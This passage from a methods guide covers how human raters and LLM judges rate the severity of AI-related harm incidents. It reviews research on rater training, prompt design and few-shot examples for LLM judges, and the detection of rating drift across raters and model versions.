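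Even raters who share a concept are not perfectly consistent, and a rater's term corrects only the consistent part of their error. Zupanc and Štrumbelj analyzed 38,910 essays from Slovenia's school-leaving exam, marked by 221 teachers over five years. They estimated that rater effects changed the typical essay's mark by about 2 points out of 50, and that a tenth of essays were at least 5 points away from the mark they deserved. Most of this error came from the same teacher being too generous with one essay and too harsh with the next, so adjusting for each teacher's offset would have left most of it in place. Reducing the rest requires more raters per essay, or more runs of an LLM judge if its error varies from run to run.

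Overlapping human ratings add to the cost. In the hate speech corpus, six of every 26 ratings went to the reference set, and each of the other comments needed four annotators. An LLM judge can cheaply rate every incident, and so connect Dana and Ben even if they never rate the same one, but the comparison is fair only if the LLM is equally severe on both companies' incidents. If it rates the second company's incidents too low, perhaps because they affect a group whose harms it underrates, the Rasch model will mistakenly estimate that Ben tends to rate high and lower the estimates of harm for every incident he rated. Having Dana and Ben both rate a few incidents from each company would expose the mistake.

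## What does training do for human raters, and what corresponds to it for a model?

The many-facet Rasch model corrects Ben's ratings after he has made them, and it can correct only the error that stays the same across incidents. Training is meant to improve the ratings he makes. Psychologists have mostly tested two kinds. Rater error training warns people about habits such as leniency and halo. Frame-of-reference training has them rate practice cases and then explains which rating each case deserved. Frame-of-reference training works considerably better, and the reason matters when writing instructions for an LLM judge.

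### Warnings about leniency and halo

In the simplest kind of error training, a trainer defines halo and leniency, shows what they look like in a set of ratings and tells people to avoid them. One version from 1975 was a five-minute lecture to managers. In a more elaborate workshop from the same year, people rated someone on videotape and then learned which errors they had made.

Both versions reduced errors they targeted. Researchers counted that as success because they assumed that ratings with fewer errors were more accurate, the same assumption that undermined the early comparisons of scale formats. In *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, Stamoulis (1990) counts only three studies of error training published before 1981 that measured accuracy, and none found an improvement. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), students who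 rated actors on video showed less halo after the training but were no more accurate. In an experiment by Bernardin and Pence (1980), trained people were less accurate than untrained people.

Bernardin and Pence thought their raters had learned a new "response set", a habit of producing ratings that fit a certain pattern. A warning about leniency implies that average ratings should be lower, and a warning about halo implies that one employee's scores should differ from each other. A rater can make both changes without looking at the employee any more carefully.

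The same could easily happen with harm. Suppose 46 of 50 chatbot answers are harmless, and a trainer shows the annotators a chart with a tall bar at level 1 and calls it a sign of leniency. An annotator who wants to do well moves six harmless answers up to level 2, which makes the chart look more balanced but adds six wrong ratings.

In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) compared error training with what she called accuracy training, an early form of frame-of-reference training. She randomly assigned 108 students to error training, accuracy training, a combination of the two, or no training. Every program lasted about 90 minutes and used the same two practice videos. The students then rated six more videos, each showing a manager talking with a problem subordinate, on five seven-point scales. Fourteen experts had supplied the reference ratings.

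| Training | Average distance from the experts' ratings | Correlation with the experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 |

(Pulakos averaged the correlations on a transformed scale, and the table converts them back.)

Here, error training brought the students' ordering of the managers closer to the experts'. Their ratings also moved slightly closer to the experts', but that improvement was not statistically significant. Without training, the students' ratings on the five scales were much more strongly correlated with each other than the experts' were, which is a measure of halo. Error training removed nearly all of that excess correlation, but the students' ratings were still more than a level away from the experts' on average.

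Adding error training to accuracy training significantly lowered the correlation with the experts' ratings. Several students who received both kinds of training told Pulakos that they had deliberately spread out their ratings to "avoid the errors", though they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly. This resembles what Bernardin and Pence had described. But the combined group also had to learn twice as much material in the same 90 minutes, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

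Accuracy training improved ratings on only three of the five scales. Pulakos suggested after seeing the results that those three had clearer anchors. The top level for developing a subordinate mentioned setting specific days to meet, for example, while the top level for rapport mentioned discussing problems "in a warm and supportive manner". If she is right, training can't make up for a vague rubric.

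### A frame-of-reference session

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981. A typical session now takes about 45 minutes:

1. The raters receive the scales, and the trainer reads the definitions and anchors aloud.
2. The trainer describes behavior that would earn different levels on each scale.
3. The group watches a practice video of someone who does well on some scales and badly on others.
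4. Everyone rates the video. The ratings go on a whiteboard, and the group discusses them.
5. The trainer gives the target rating for each scale and explains why the performance deserves it.

The mixed performance in the third step is useful because a rater who relies on one overall impression will get some scales wrong and find out.

A harm team could run the same session with written incidents. Suppose a chatbot gives a self-employed plumber the wrong tax deadline, and he receives a $6,000 penalty. His accountant writes to the tax office, which cancels it. Four raters use the five-level scale, where level 3 means the harm took outside help to put right but left no lasting effect. They answer 2, 3, 3 and 4. The trainer says the target is 3, because an accountant had to step in and the plumber did not lose the money. The rater who chose 4 had treated the penalty as financial ruin and now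 knows that a canceled penalty doesn't count. The rater who chose 2 thought the plumber could have written the letter himself. That objection is reasonable, because the rubric doesn't say whether "outside help" means help the person needed or any help he used.

Training is meant to give raters a shared idea of what the levels mean. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* tested whether it does. After training, raters' ideas about performance were closer to a reference than a control group's were, and raters whose ideas were closer to the reference also rated more accurately.

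Bernardin and Buckley intended frame-of-reference training mainly for raters with unusual standards, since the others would only hear what they already knew. Stamoulis tested this by training both kinds of rater. The training improved accuracy, but the raters with unusual standards did not benefit more than the rest. On that evidence, a team rating harm has little reason to train only its outliers.

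### How much more accurate do raters become?

Researchers usually report the effect of training as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose untrained annotators miss the experts' rating by 0.8 levels on average and trained annotators miss it by 0.6. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.4, d is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If the errors in each group are normally distributed, the average trained annotator would be more accurate than about 69% of the untrained ones.

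Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis estimated that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy by a d of 0.83, which would put the average trained rater ahead of about 80% of untrained ones. Roch, Woehr and colleagues included over four times as many studies in *Rater training revisited* (2012) and estimated a d of 0.50. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud report both figures in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019) and cite Roch and colleagues' suggestion that the gap may come from differences in sample size, the number of effects and how the studies measured accuracy. The later figure is probably safer to plan with because it rests on more evidence.

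How useful the gain is also depends on the measure. Roch and colleagues found one of the largest improvements on Walter Borman's index, which correlates a rater's scores with the experts'. As Stamoulis points out, that index ignores the distance between the two sets of scores, so a company with a cut-off at level 4 can't tell from a gain on it how many fewer incidents would be rated on the wrong side of the cut-off.

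A later analysis pooled four similar laboratory experiments, including Hoffman and colleagues' comparison of training with examples on the form, to see which cases training helps with. Of the students, 302 had frame-of-reference training and 169 had a control session of the same length, in which a trainer read out the definitions and showed a general video about appraisal. All 471 then rated two 15-minute videos, one of a manager handling a meeting well and one of a manager handling it badly.

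The analysis divided the variation in each group's ratings into parts.

| Source of variation | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the good and the bad manager | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters disagreeing about the size of that difference | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Remainder, including random error | 25.9% | 39.3% |

(Smaller sources make up the rest.) The universities where the sessions took place made almost no difference.

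Almost all of the gain came from ratings of the bad manager. Both groups rated the good manager about the same, but untrained students rated the bad manager higher than trained students did on five of the six ratings. If the same pattern held for harm ratings, untrained annotators would mainly underrate serious incidents, which would be the more dangerous mistake.

The evidence for this is thin, however. There were only two videos, so other differences between the managers, such as age or looks, could have contributed. The control group also had no practice video, so practice alone might explain the result. A larger share of variation shows only that trained students rated the two managers further apart relative to the noise, which would also have happened if they had exaggerated the difference.

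### Practice, feedback and the lecture

Many early experiments had the same weakness as the pooled one. Stamoulis lists three in which the frame-of-reference group got practice and feedback and the comparison groups did not. In one of those, frame-of-reference training also lasted 30 minutes, while error training lasted 15.

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, separated the components of training and compared them with a more demanding control group. Making practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Teaching raters the standards made them agree more with each other but did not improve their accuracy.

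This fits a result from 1980, when Bernardin and Pence also tested a forerunner of frame-of-reference training that had a lecture and a discussion but no practice cases. People who had it were more accurate than those who had error training, but no more accurate than those with no training.

A lecture could make raters agree more without making them more accurate. If a trainer says that money matters less than injury, everyone may start rating financial losses lower. Their ratings would then be closer together, but they would need feedback on the plumber's case to learn whether they had gone too low.

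In Hoffman and colleagues' laboratory results, however, examples printed on the form improved accuracy without any practice. This may be because raters could look at the form while rating, whereas they had to remember a lecture. But in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a written list of benchmarks for rating how well dogs search was not enough for at least some specialist dog handlers.

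### Does it work on the job, and does it last?

Most of the evidence comes from students who watched strangers on video and rated them straight away. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) is a partial exception. It studied 66 raters from a statewide writing assessment, but it compared two ways of delivering the training. Raczynski notes that there is far less research on training essay raters than on training people who do workplace appraisals. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations for doctors who observe trainees, concludes that training can reduce the differences between raters but not eliminate them.

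In separate studies, Rosales Sánchez and colleagues followed 85 students and 42 employees for a month. Each person received one of three short training programs, all three combined, or no training. In both studies, the combined program brought ratings of performance on assigned tasks closest to the experts' ratings. It also improved the employees' ratings of helpful behavior outside those tasks, but not the students'. These results are hard to reconcile with Pulakos's finding that adding error training did harm, but they don't overturn it, because the student groups had only 15 to 19 people each.

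Rosales Sánchez and colleagues also measured how accurately people noticed events in a short film. Scores rose after the training and again a month later, whichever program people had taken, most likely because they were becoming familiar with the film. A team that tests its harm annotators on the same 20 incidents before and after a session could easily mistake familiarity with the incidents for learning.

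The 1975 workshop on rating errors still had an effect on those errors after six months, but that doesn't show how long accuracy lasts. Since there is so little evidence, a team would do better to retest its raters with new cases than to assume a yearly session is enough.

Raters may also need retraining when the rating format changes. In one experiment, raters using behaviorally anchored scales improved most after training on those scales, and raters using behavioral observation scales improved only after training on that format. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* likewise reports higher agreement when the training matched the format.

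### Giving a model the rubric

For an LLM judge, the simplest counterpart to training is the rubric in the prompt. The rubric resembles the trainer's reading of the scales, except that it is available for every rating, as the printed examples were for Hoffman's students.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models match human ratings when given only the rubric. They used five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on student essays, two sets of biology tasks and HarmBench, a collection of chatbot answers to harmful requests. They measured error as the average distance from human ratings, as a share of the scale. With only the rubric, GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench was 0.098, or about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

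HarmBench is the closest of these tests to harm rating, but it doesn't measure how severe the harm is. Three people scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal, and Dev and colleagues added up the scores. A total of 2 may mean only that two of the three people thought the chatbot had complied. An answer that helps someone insult a neighbor and one that helps someone attack a hospital's computers could both get a 3.

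Dev and colleagues also compared the judge with people on the essays. Three administrative assistants completed a training module and rated 47 essays, with an average error of 0.159. GPT-4.1, given only the rubric, had a slightly lower average error of 0.134 on the full set of 235 essays. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that three people are too few to represent trained raters in general, but the comparison shows that a model with a rubric in its prompt can rate about as accurately as some trained people.

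### Worked examples

The prompt can also contain cases that experts have already rated, which is closer to the practice part of frame-of-reference training. In the plumber's case, the prompt would describe the incident, give the rating as level 3, and explain that an accountant had to step in and that the penalty left no lasting loss.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present open-source software for running LLM judges with rubrics and measure the effect of giving the judge examples. Their judge, Gemini-3-Flash, decided whether students' chemistry answers met specific criteria, such as whether an answer gave a particular explanation. It matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions without examples and on 80.7% with five examples. The examples corrected 54 decisions but introduced errors in 32 others.

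The examples in Autorubric pair an answer with the correct verdict. Frame-of-reference training also explains the verdict, so adding reasons to the examples might help more, but the Autorubric experiment doesn't test that.

The effect of examples also varied by model. Rao and Callison-Burch had three judges rate a set of chatbot conversations on six criteria, four of them ordinal, first with three examples and then with none.

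| Judge | Exact matches with examples | Change when the examples were removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.4% | −0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.0% | −2.7 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 19.4% | +2.1 points |

LLaMA did slightly better without the examples. These differences are small, and each setup ran only once, so some may be due to chance. A language model also wrote the conversations and the reference labels, so the percentages partly measure agreement with another model. The percentages differ much more between judges than between setups with and without examples. As with the 0–5 and 0–100 scales, switching to a better model made more difference than adjusting the instructions.

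The choice of examples in the prompt also matters. Autorubric balances them so that the judge sees similar numbers of "met" and "not met" verdicts and isn't biased toward the more frequent one. Such a bias would be the LLM version of what Bernardin and Pence saw in human raters, who learned what the distribution of ratings should look like rather than how to judge a case. A harm prompt with four catastrophes and one harmless answer might bias a judge toward catastrophic ratings. Li, Dou and colleagues found that even a single scored example can pull other ratings toward its own level.

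Contrasting pairs seem a sensible choice. *Teaching raters to see*, written for people who train assessors in the health professions, lists the comparison of neighboring levels as one of the usual exercises. The plumber's case could appear next to a level 2 case in which he cancels the penalty himself by ticking a box on the tax office's website.

### Letting software rewrite the prompt

A trainer who sees every group of raters make the same mistake will change the explanation. Software can do something similar for an LLM judge by rewriting the prompt and checking whether the ratings improve. Dev and colleagues tried several such methods, with poor results on HarmBench. The table shows each judge's error (lower is better).

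| Judge | Original rubric | Split into weighted sub-questions | Rewritten by an LLM | Optimized with DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| GPT-4o | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.524 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.436 | 0.116 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.153 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.437 | 0.149 |

For the fourth column, an LLM rewrote the rubric, with instructions to make it clearer by adding concrete rules, a role for the judge and examples of hard cases. On HarmBench, the error roughly tripled or quadrupled for most judges. Dev and colleagues suggest that extra detail can add noise. But four different models had almost exactly the same error, which looks more like a specific fault in the new rubric, perhaps one that made them all give nearly every answer the same score. On the essays, the same method hardly changed the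 error for most judges. The HarmBench result is therefore better evidence that an automatic rewrite can go badly wrong than that detailed rubrics are harmful.

DSPy is a program that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the one that does best on a set of scored examples. Dev and colleagues didn't want to use up their few expert ratings on this, so they had GPT-4.1 write new answers meant to deserve particular scores. They kept an answer if a second model gave it the intended score, and a person then looked over the results. The prompt DSPy chose for GPT-4.1 had nearly five times the error of the original prompt on real answers. They think the prompts became too closely adapted to the artificial ones.

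Comparing the two prompts on just 50 real answers with human ratings would probably have caught these failures, because the error was 0.10 for one prompt and above 0.40 for the other.

Splitting the rubric into sub-questions raised the error for every judge on HarmBench. But on one of the biology sets, the experts already had lists of specific items to look for, and checking one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144, but with 48 questions that difference could be chance. Weaker judges may lose track of a long list. For harm, questions with factual answers, such as whether anyone died, are probably safer to separate than questions such as how serious the consequences were.

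Rao and Callison-Burch had more success with rewriting, although on a different task. They had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write peer reviews of ten papers, and a judge scored the reviews on ten criteria. With a one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47. After another model rewrote the instruction using a list of the failed criteria and the reasons they failed, the score rose to 0.85, about the same as with an expert's instructions (0.82). When a different judge scored new reviews, the improvement was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's instructions scored higher, at 0.78.

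The starting point probably explains much of the contrast. A vague one-line instruction leaves a lot to improve, while Dev and colleagues started with rubrics that people had already developed carefully. The feedback in the review experiment also named specific failures, as a trainer would, but the smaller gain under the second judge suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the first judge.

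### Fine-tuning on expert ratings

In fine-tuning, developers show the model many cases with the correct ratings and adjust its weights to bring its own ratings closer to them.

An earlier team had fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small and much older language model, on the chemistry answers. It matched the human graders on 86.8% of decisions, compared with 80.7% for Gemini-3-Flash with five examples. But RoBERTa had trained on far more examples, roughly 6,500 graded decisions if the test's 819 were a tenth of the data, all on the same 27 criteria. A harm team would need a similar supply of expert ratings, and might have to start again after changing an anchor.

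Fine-tuning a model on other rating tasks is a poor substitute for fine-tuning it on the task at hand. Dev and colleagues also tested Prometheus, a family of open models fine-tuned to rate text in general. Its error was 0.346 on HarmBench and 0.286 on the essays, at least twice that of any of the five ordinary models given the same rubric. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the older, weaker model that Prometheus was built on. A weak model can still do well after fine-tuning on thousands of examples of the exact task, but fine-tuning on rating in general doesn't make up for its weakness.

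No experiment here fine-tuned a judge on expert ratings of harm severity, so the chemistry result only hints at what that might achieve. Expert ratings can also be used to statistically recalibrate the judge's scores afterward, without changing the model.

### What a model doesn't take away from training

A person remembers at least some of a training session the next day. An LLM judge that works from a prompt keeps nothing between calls unless someone adds it to the next prompt. Its training therefore can't fade, so one of the big unknowns about human raters doesn't apply. But if an expert tells the judge that the plumber's case is a 3 and nobody adds that to the prompt, the next call starts from the same rubric as before.

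McCusker and Hauenstein's raters became more accurate just from making practice ratings, and more so with feedback. A model judge does not improve from practice alone, however many times it rates the same incidents. The effects of fine-tuning last, but only in the tuned model, so a team that moves to a newer one has to fine-tune again.

Discussion is harder to replace. The rater who gave the plumber's case a 2 exposed a gap in the rubric when he explained his rating. An LLM judge can also explain its ratings, and Autorubric requires an explanation for every verdict. But Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalizations after the fact, so a plausible reason for a 2 may not be what led the judge to choose it. The team can still use the explanation as a suggestion, define "outside help" more exactly, and check whether the ratings change.

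A training session with human raters is worth holding even if a model will do most of the rating. It shows where the rubric is unclear and produces practice cases, target ratings and reasons that can go straight into the model's prompt. Some of those cases should stay out of the prompt so that the team can use them to test whether the examples help the model rate cases it hasn't seen.

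## How do ratings drift over time, and how is drift detected?

If the average harm rating of a company's incidents rises from 2.1 in spring to 2.5 in autumn, either the incidents have become worse or the raters now give higher levels to the same kind of incident. The second is drift, and a company that overlooks it could blame a new chatbot for harm it didn't cause.

Most of the evidence on drift comes from exam marking and classroom observation, and hardly any from performance appraisal. Exam boards are well placed to study drift because many people mark answers to the same question for days or weeks, often with expert-marked answers mixed in. A supervisor might rate only six people once a year, which gives researchers little to compare.

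### Offset, accuracy and use of levels

Suppose a rater gives five incidents the same ratings as the experts in January. By June, the rater's ratings of those incidents could have changed in three ways.

| | V | W | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, and the rater in January | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| June, after drift in offset | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| June, after drift in accuracy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.0 |
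| June, after drift in use of levels | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

A monthly chart of average ratings would reveal only the drift in offset. When accuracy drifts, the rater's errors go in both directions and cancel out in the average. When the use of levels drifts, the rater in this example avoids both ends of the scale, so the changes roughly balance out in the average, even though the one catastrophe is now rated as only a serious incident.

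Researchers have found all three in exam marking. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analyzed the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take for university credit. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as the marking went on, and others changed how they used the levels.

*Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated raters' offsets over five successive periods of marking an essay from California's Golden State Examination. The offsets moved toward the group's mean. Some raters also favored extreme scores or particular levels, though this was hard to detect over such short periods.

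Hoskens and Wilson wanted to test whether feedback reduces drift. They gave statistics to the "table leaders" who supervised the raters, and the leaders passed on their interpretation. The planned comparison with a control condition failed, apparently because of contamination among the table leaders, so the study can't show whether feedback affected the raters. Moving toward the mean also doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate, because the whole group may share a mistake.

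### Do raters settle down?

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, found that the differences between raters grew over time. Raters scored lessons by 458 middle school teachers over two years. Each rater's tendency to score high or low changed a great deal during the first days of observation and kept changing for nearly two years. These trends explained only a modest part of the variation in scores, but errors on particular lessons and lasting differences between raters explained more.

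The exam markers worked for a few days at a supervised table, while the lesson raters scored for two years, which may explain why only the exam markers converged. A harm team that rates incidents all year is probably more like the lesson raters.

Other studies also suggest that a short trial can miss drift. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes how McKinley and Boulet followed raters of a clinical skills exam for three months. Raters who were stable from week to week sometimes drifted over the longer period. Drift can also occur within days. In a study by Congdon and McQueen, 16 raters marked the work of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days, and individual raters' offsets differed significantly from day to day.

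*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 University of Bristol report, compared markers' scores on England's 2008 writing test for 14-year-olds with an expert panel's scores at a series of checks. Most changes over time were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, however, new markers had become half a mark more generous by the fifth check, and experienced markers a quarter of a mark.

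Both groups were too harsh at first, by 0.9 and 0.4 of a mark, so this drift made them more accurate. Correcting every change in the raters would have undone the improvement. The markers knew that the agency was monitoring them and could dismiss them for poor results, so they may have taken more care with the checks than with ordinary scripts.

In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) studied the same test and found no significant drift in the markers' average offset, although individual markers' offsets were significantly unstable. A group's average can stay stable while its members drift in different directions. The two studies probably share data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

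### When drift hardly matters

The best evidence that drift can be harmless comes from a large American school test. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes research by three of the company's own staff, Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, who compared raters' scores with experts' scores on benchmark answers from the test's 2016, 2017 and 2018 administrations.

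Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable, and scoring of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay scoring became slightly harsher on some qualities and moderately more generous on others. The accumulated drift was estimated to have changed students' scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points long.

The company has a commercial interest in showing that its scoring is stable, but the result is plausible because a student's score combines many answers, so harsher scoring on one can cancel more generous scoring on another. An incident that gets a single rating on a single question lacks this protection. If that rating drifts from 4 to 3, the incident no longer reaches the response team.

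Park also found that drift in offset had little effect, this time in simulations. When simulated raters became harsher or more generous between two exams, a statistical model still assigned essays to the right levels about as often as before. Changes in how well raters could tell good essays from weaker ones mattered more. But the model could allow for a changed offset because it estimated where each rater drew the line between levels. A company that uses raw ratings would not have this correction and would get the wrong levels.

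Correcting for offsets works only while the estimates are recent. Park describes a study by Harik and colleagues, also on a clinical skills exam, in which corrections made scores more precise when applied within a month or two. After five or six months, corrections based on the old estimates were ineffective and sometimes made matters worse. A team that estimates in January that Ben rates a level too high shouldn't still correct him by that amount in July. Versions of the many-facet Rasch model can give each rater a separate term for each period. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) improves the estimates by linking each term to the one before, since offsets tend to change gradually.

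### Why rescoring old items can mislead

The usual way to detect drift is to have current raters rate some old items and compare the results with the original ratings. A difference can come from the raters or from the choice of items.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the testing organization ETS, demonstrate this with a scale that has only two scores, 1 and 2. Today's raters give a 1 to half of the old papers scored 1 and a 2 to the other half, and they split the old papers scored 2 the same way. The raters behave the same way in all three rows of the table, and only the set of 100 old papers they rescored differs.

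| Old papers chosen | Average old score | Average new score | What seems to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scored 1 and 50 scored 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No drift |
| 10 scored 1 and 90 scored 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Raters became stricter |
| 80 scored 1 and 20 scored 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Raters became more lenient |

In the standard test for paired scores, a statistic of about 2 is normally enough to report drift. Both apparent changes are well above that threshold, with a statistic of 6.83 for the supposedly stricter raters and 4.66, in the opposite direction, for the supposedly lenient ones.

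Raters who score at random are an extreme case, but the problem affects any rater who makes errors. When old papers scored 1 or 2 are rescored on the same two-point scale, a 2 can only stay or fall, and a 1 can only stay or rise. The same thing happens at the ends of a harm scale. Suppose a team re-rates 40 incidents that last year's raters put at level 5. A few were really 4s that had been rated too high. Today's raters put those at 4, and the team wrongly concludes that its raters now take catastrophes less seriously.

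One solution is to choose old items in the same proportions as the original ratings, which limited false alarms in Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations. But if 94% of a chatbot's outputs are at level 1, a sample of 100 may contain only one or two serious cases. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running survey of American pupils, includes extra papers with rare scores, partly to help its staff diagnose problems at those levels.

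### Comparing like with like

The other solution has to be planned in advance, because a second rater must rate some of the items during the original period. Later, the team takes items that had the same first rating and compares the second ratings from that period with today's ratings. Both sets are repeat ratings of items chosen for their first rating, so selection affects them equally.

In this constructed example, the team rescores incidents that were at level 4 or 5 last year.

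| First rating last year | Average second rating last year | Average rating this year | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | None |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 lower |

Comparing this year's ratings with the first ratings would have shown similar falls at both levels, 0.4 for the old 5s and 0.5 for the old 4s, but comparing them with the second ratings shows that only the old 4s drifted. For a company that acts on incidents at level 4 and above, drift in the 4s is more urgent than drift in the 5s.

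Donoghue and Sgammato also combine the results for each level into one test. They tried several versions in 78,750 simulated situations, each repeated 1,000 times, with between 50 and 1,000 rescored papers. The average false-alarm rate was about 2% or lower, whichever papers they chose. On average, the tests detected real changes 75% to 79% of the time, but much less often with only 50 papers. The version that did best weights each level by how often the original raters used it.

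These tests mainly detect drift in offset. Suppose second raters used to repeat the first rating 80% of the time on a two-level scale, and now do so only 50% of the time. Ratings of old 1s rise by 0.3 on average, and ratings of old 2s fall by 0.3. If both levels are equally common, the weighted result is zero, even though the second ratings now match the first no more often than chance. One version of the test prevents this cancellation by squaring the result for each level before adding them. But in the simulations, all versions did poorly when raters' ability to tell papers apart changed and the average level did not. To detect drift in accuracy, a team also needs incidents with expert ratings.

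### What can change in an LLM judge

An LLM judge doesn't get tired or pick up habits from colleagues, as human raters can. Its ratings may vary from run to run, but they should not drift if its model, software and instructions stay the same. Drift therefore means that someone has changed one of these, possibly without telling the team that uses the judge.

| What changes | Example | How to test its effect |
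|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces one release with the next | Run both versions with the same prompt on the same system |
| Serving system | The provider compresses the model to run it more cheaply | Run the same open-weight model on both systems |
| Prompt | The team adds a definition of "outside help" | Run both prompts on the same model |
| Context | The judge rates ten incidents in one conversation instead of one at a time | Rate the same incidents alone and in different orders |

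Context affects human raters too. Park describes an experiment by Hughes and Keeling in which raters gave an essay a higher score when it followed a poor essay, even though they had model essays to refer to. Rating each incident in a new conversation prevents this effect in an LLM judge, unless the prompt contains other cases.

If a team changes two things at once, it should test all the combinations. For example, a new prompt that adds a definition might raise the old model's average rating by 0.2, while a new model might lower the average by 0.1 with the old prompt. Adding these effects predicts that the new model with the new prompt will rate 0.1 higher than the old model with the old prompt, but it might rate 0.5 higher because it applies the definition more literally.

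### Five version changes

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit is the most thorough test of version changes here. Its 12 LLM judges scored 2,377 school essays. On the 977 Portuguese essays, the judges' offsets spanned 219 points out of 1,000, and sampling error hardly affects that spread (the 95% interval is 212 to 226 points).

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. In the table, a positive shift means the newer model gave higher marks to the same Portuguese essays. The last column gives the 90% interval for the change in weighted kappa with the human scores.

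| Change of model | Shift in average score | Change in weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. They had no common direction, even among models from one company, so a team can't predict the next shift from the last. The change from Sonnet 4 to 4.5 made scores more generous, and the change from 4.5 to 4.6 more than reversed it.

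Sunkavalli ran all the judges through one commercial service, Amazon Bedrock, so the comparisons can't separate the models from the systems that ran them. The service could also change, without notice, what some model names referred to. As a precaution, Sunkavalli had every judge rescore the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, partway through and at the end. During the study, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4 as an outdated model, so it stopped responding and failed all 12 checks. A team that wants to compare a new judge with its predecessor should therefore save the old judge's ratings before losing access to it.

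Changes to the prompt also affected how harshly the judges scored. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order from harshest to most generous (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed the order considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved some judges' offsets by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Changing the temperature shifted the average score by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

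### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version shifts the scores while its agreement with humans stays the same. None of the five changes met that criterion, and in four of them agreement clearly changed as well.

The exception, Llama, shows how silent drift could happen. Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points above the human average, and Llama 4 scored them 40 points below it. The scores fell by 71 points (the individual figures are rounded), but their distance from the human average hardly changed, which is probably why kappa hardly changed either. The other four judges moved clearly closer to or further from the human scores, and kappa rose or fell accordingly. A team that tracks only agreement may therefore miss a judge's shift from scoring too high to scoring too low.

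Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting the offsets would change which judges agreed best with humans. The corrections reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. A team can probably choose a judge by its agreement with humans and correct its offset afterward. But the test could have missed real reversals smaller than about 0.11, so it doesn't show which of two closely matched judges agrees better with humans.

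### A monitor with 20 essays

After seeing the main results, Sunkavalli tested a simple alarm. Both versions of a judge score the same 20 essays three times each, and a paired test checks whether the average difference between their scores is further from zero than chance would explain. The alarm detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. It couldn't reliably detect the 19-point change in Opus with 20 essays; that took about 100.

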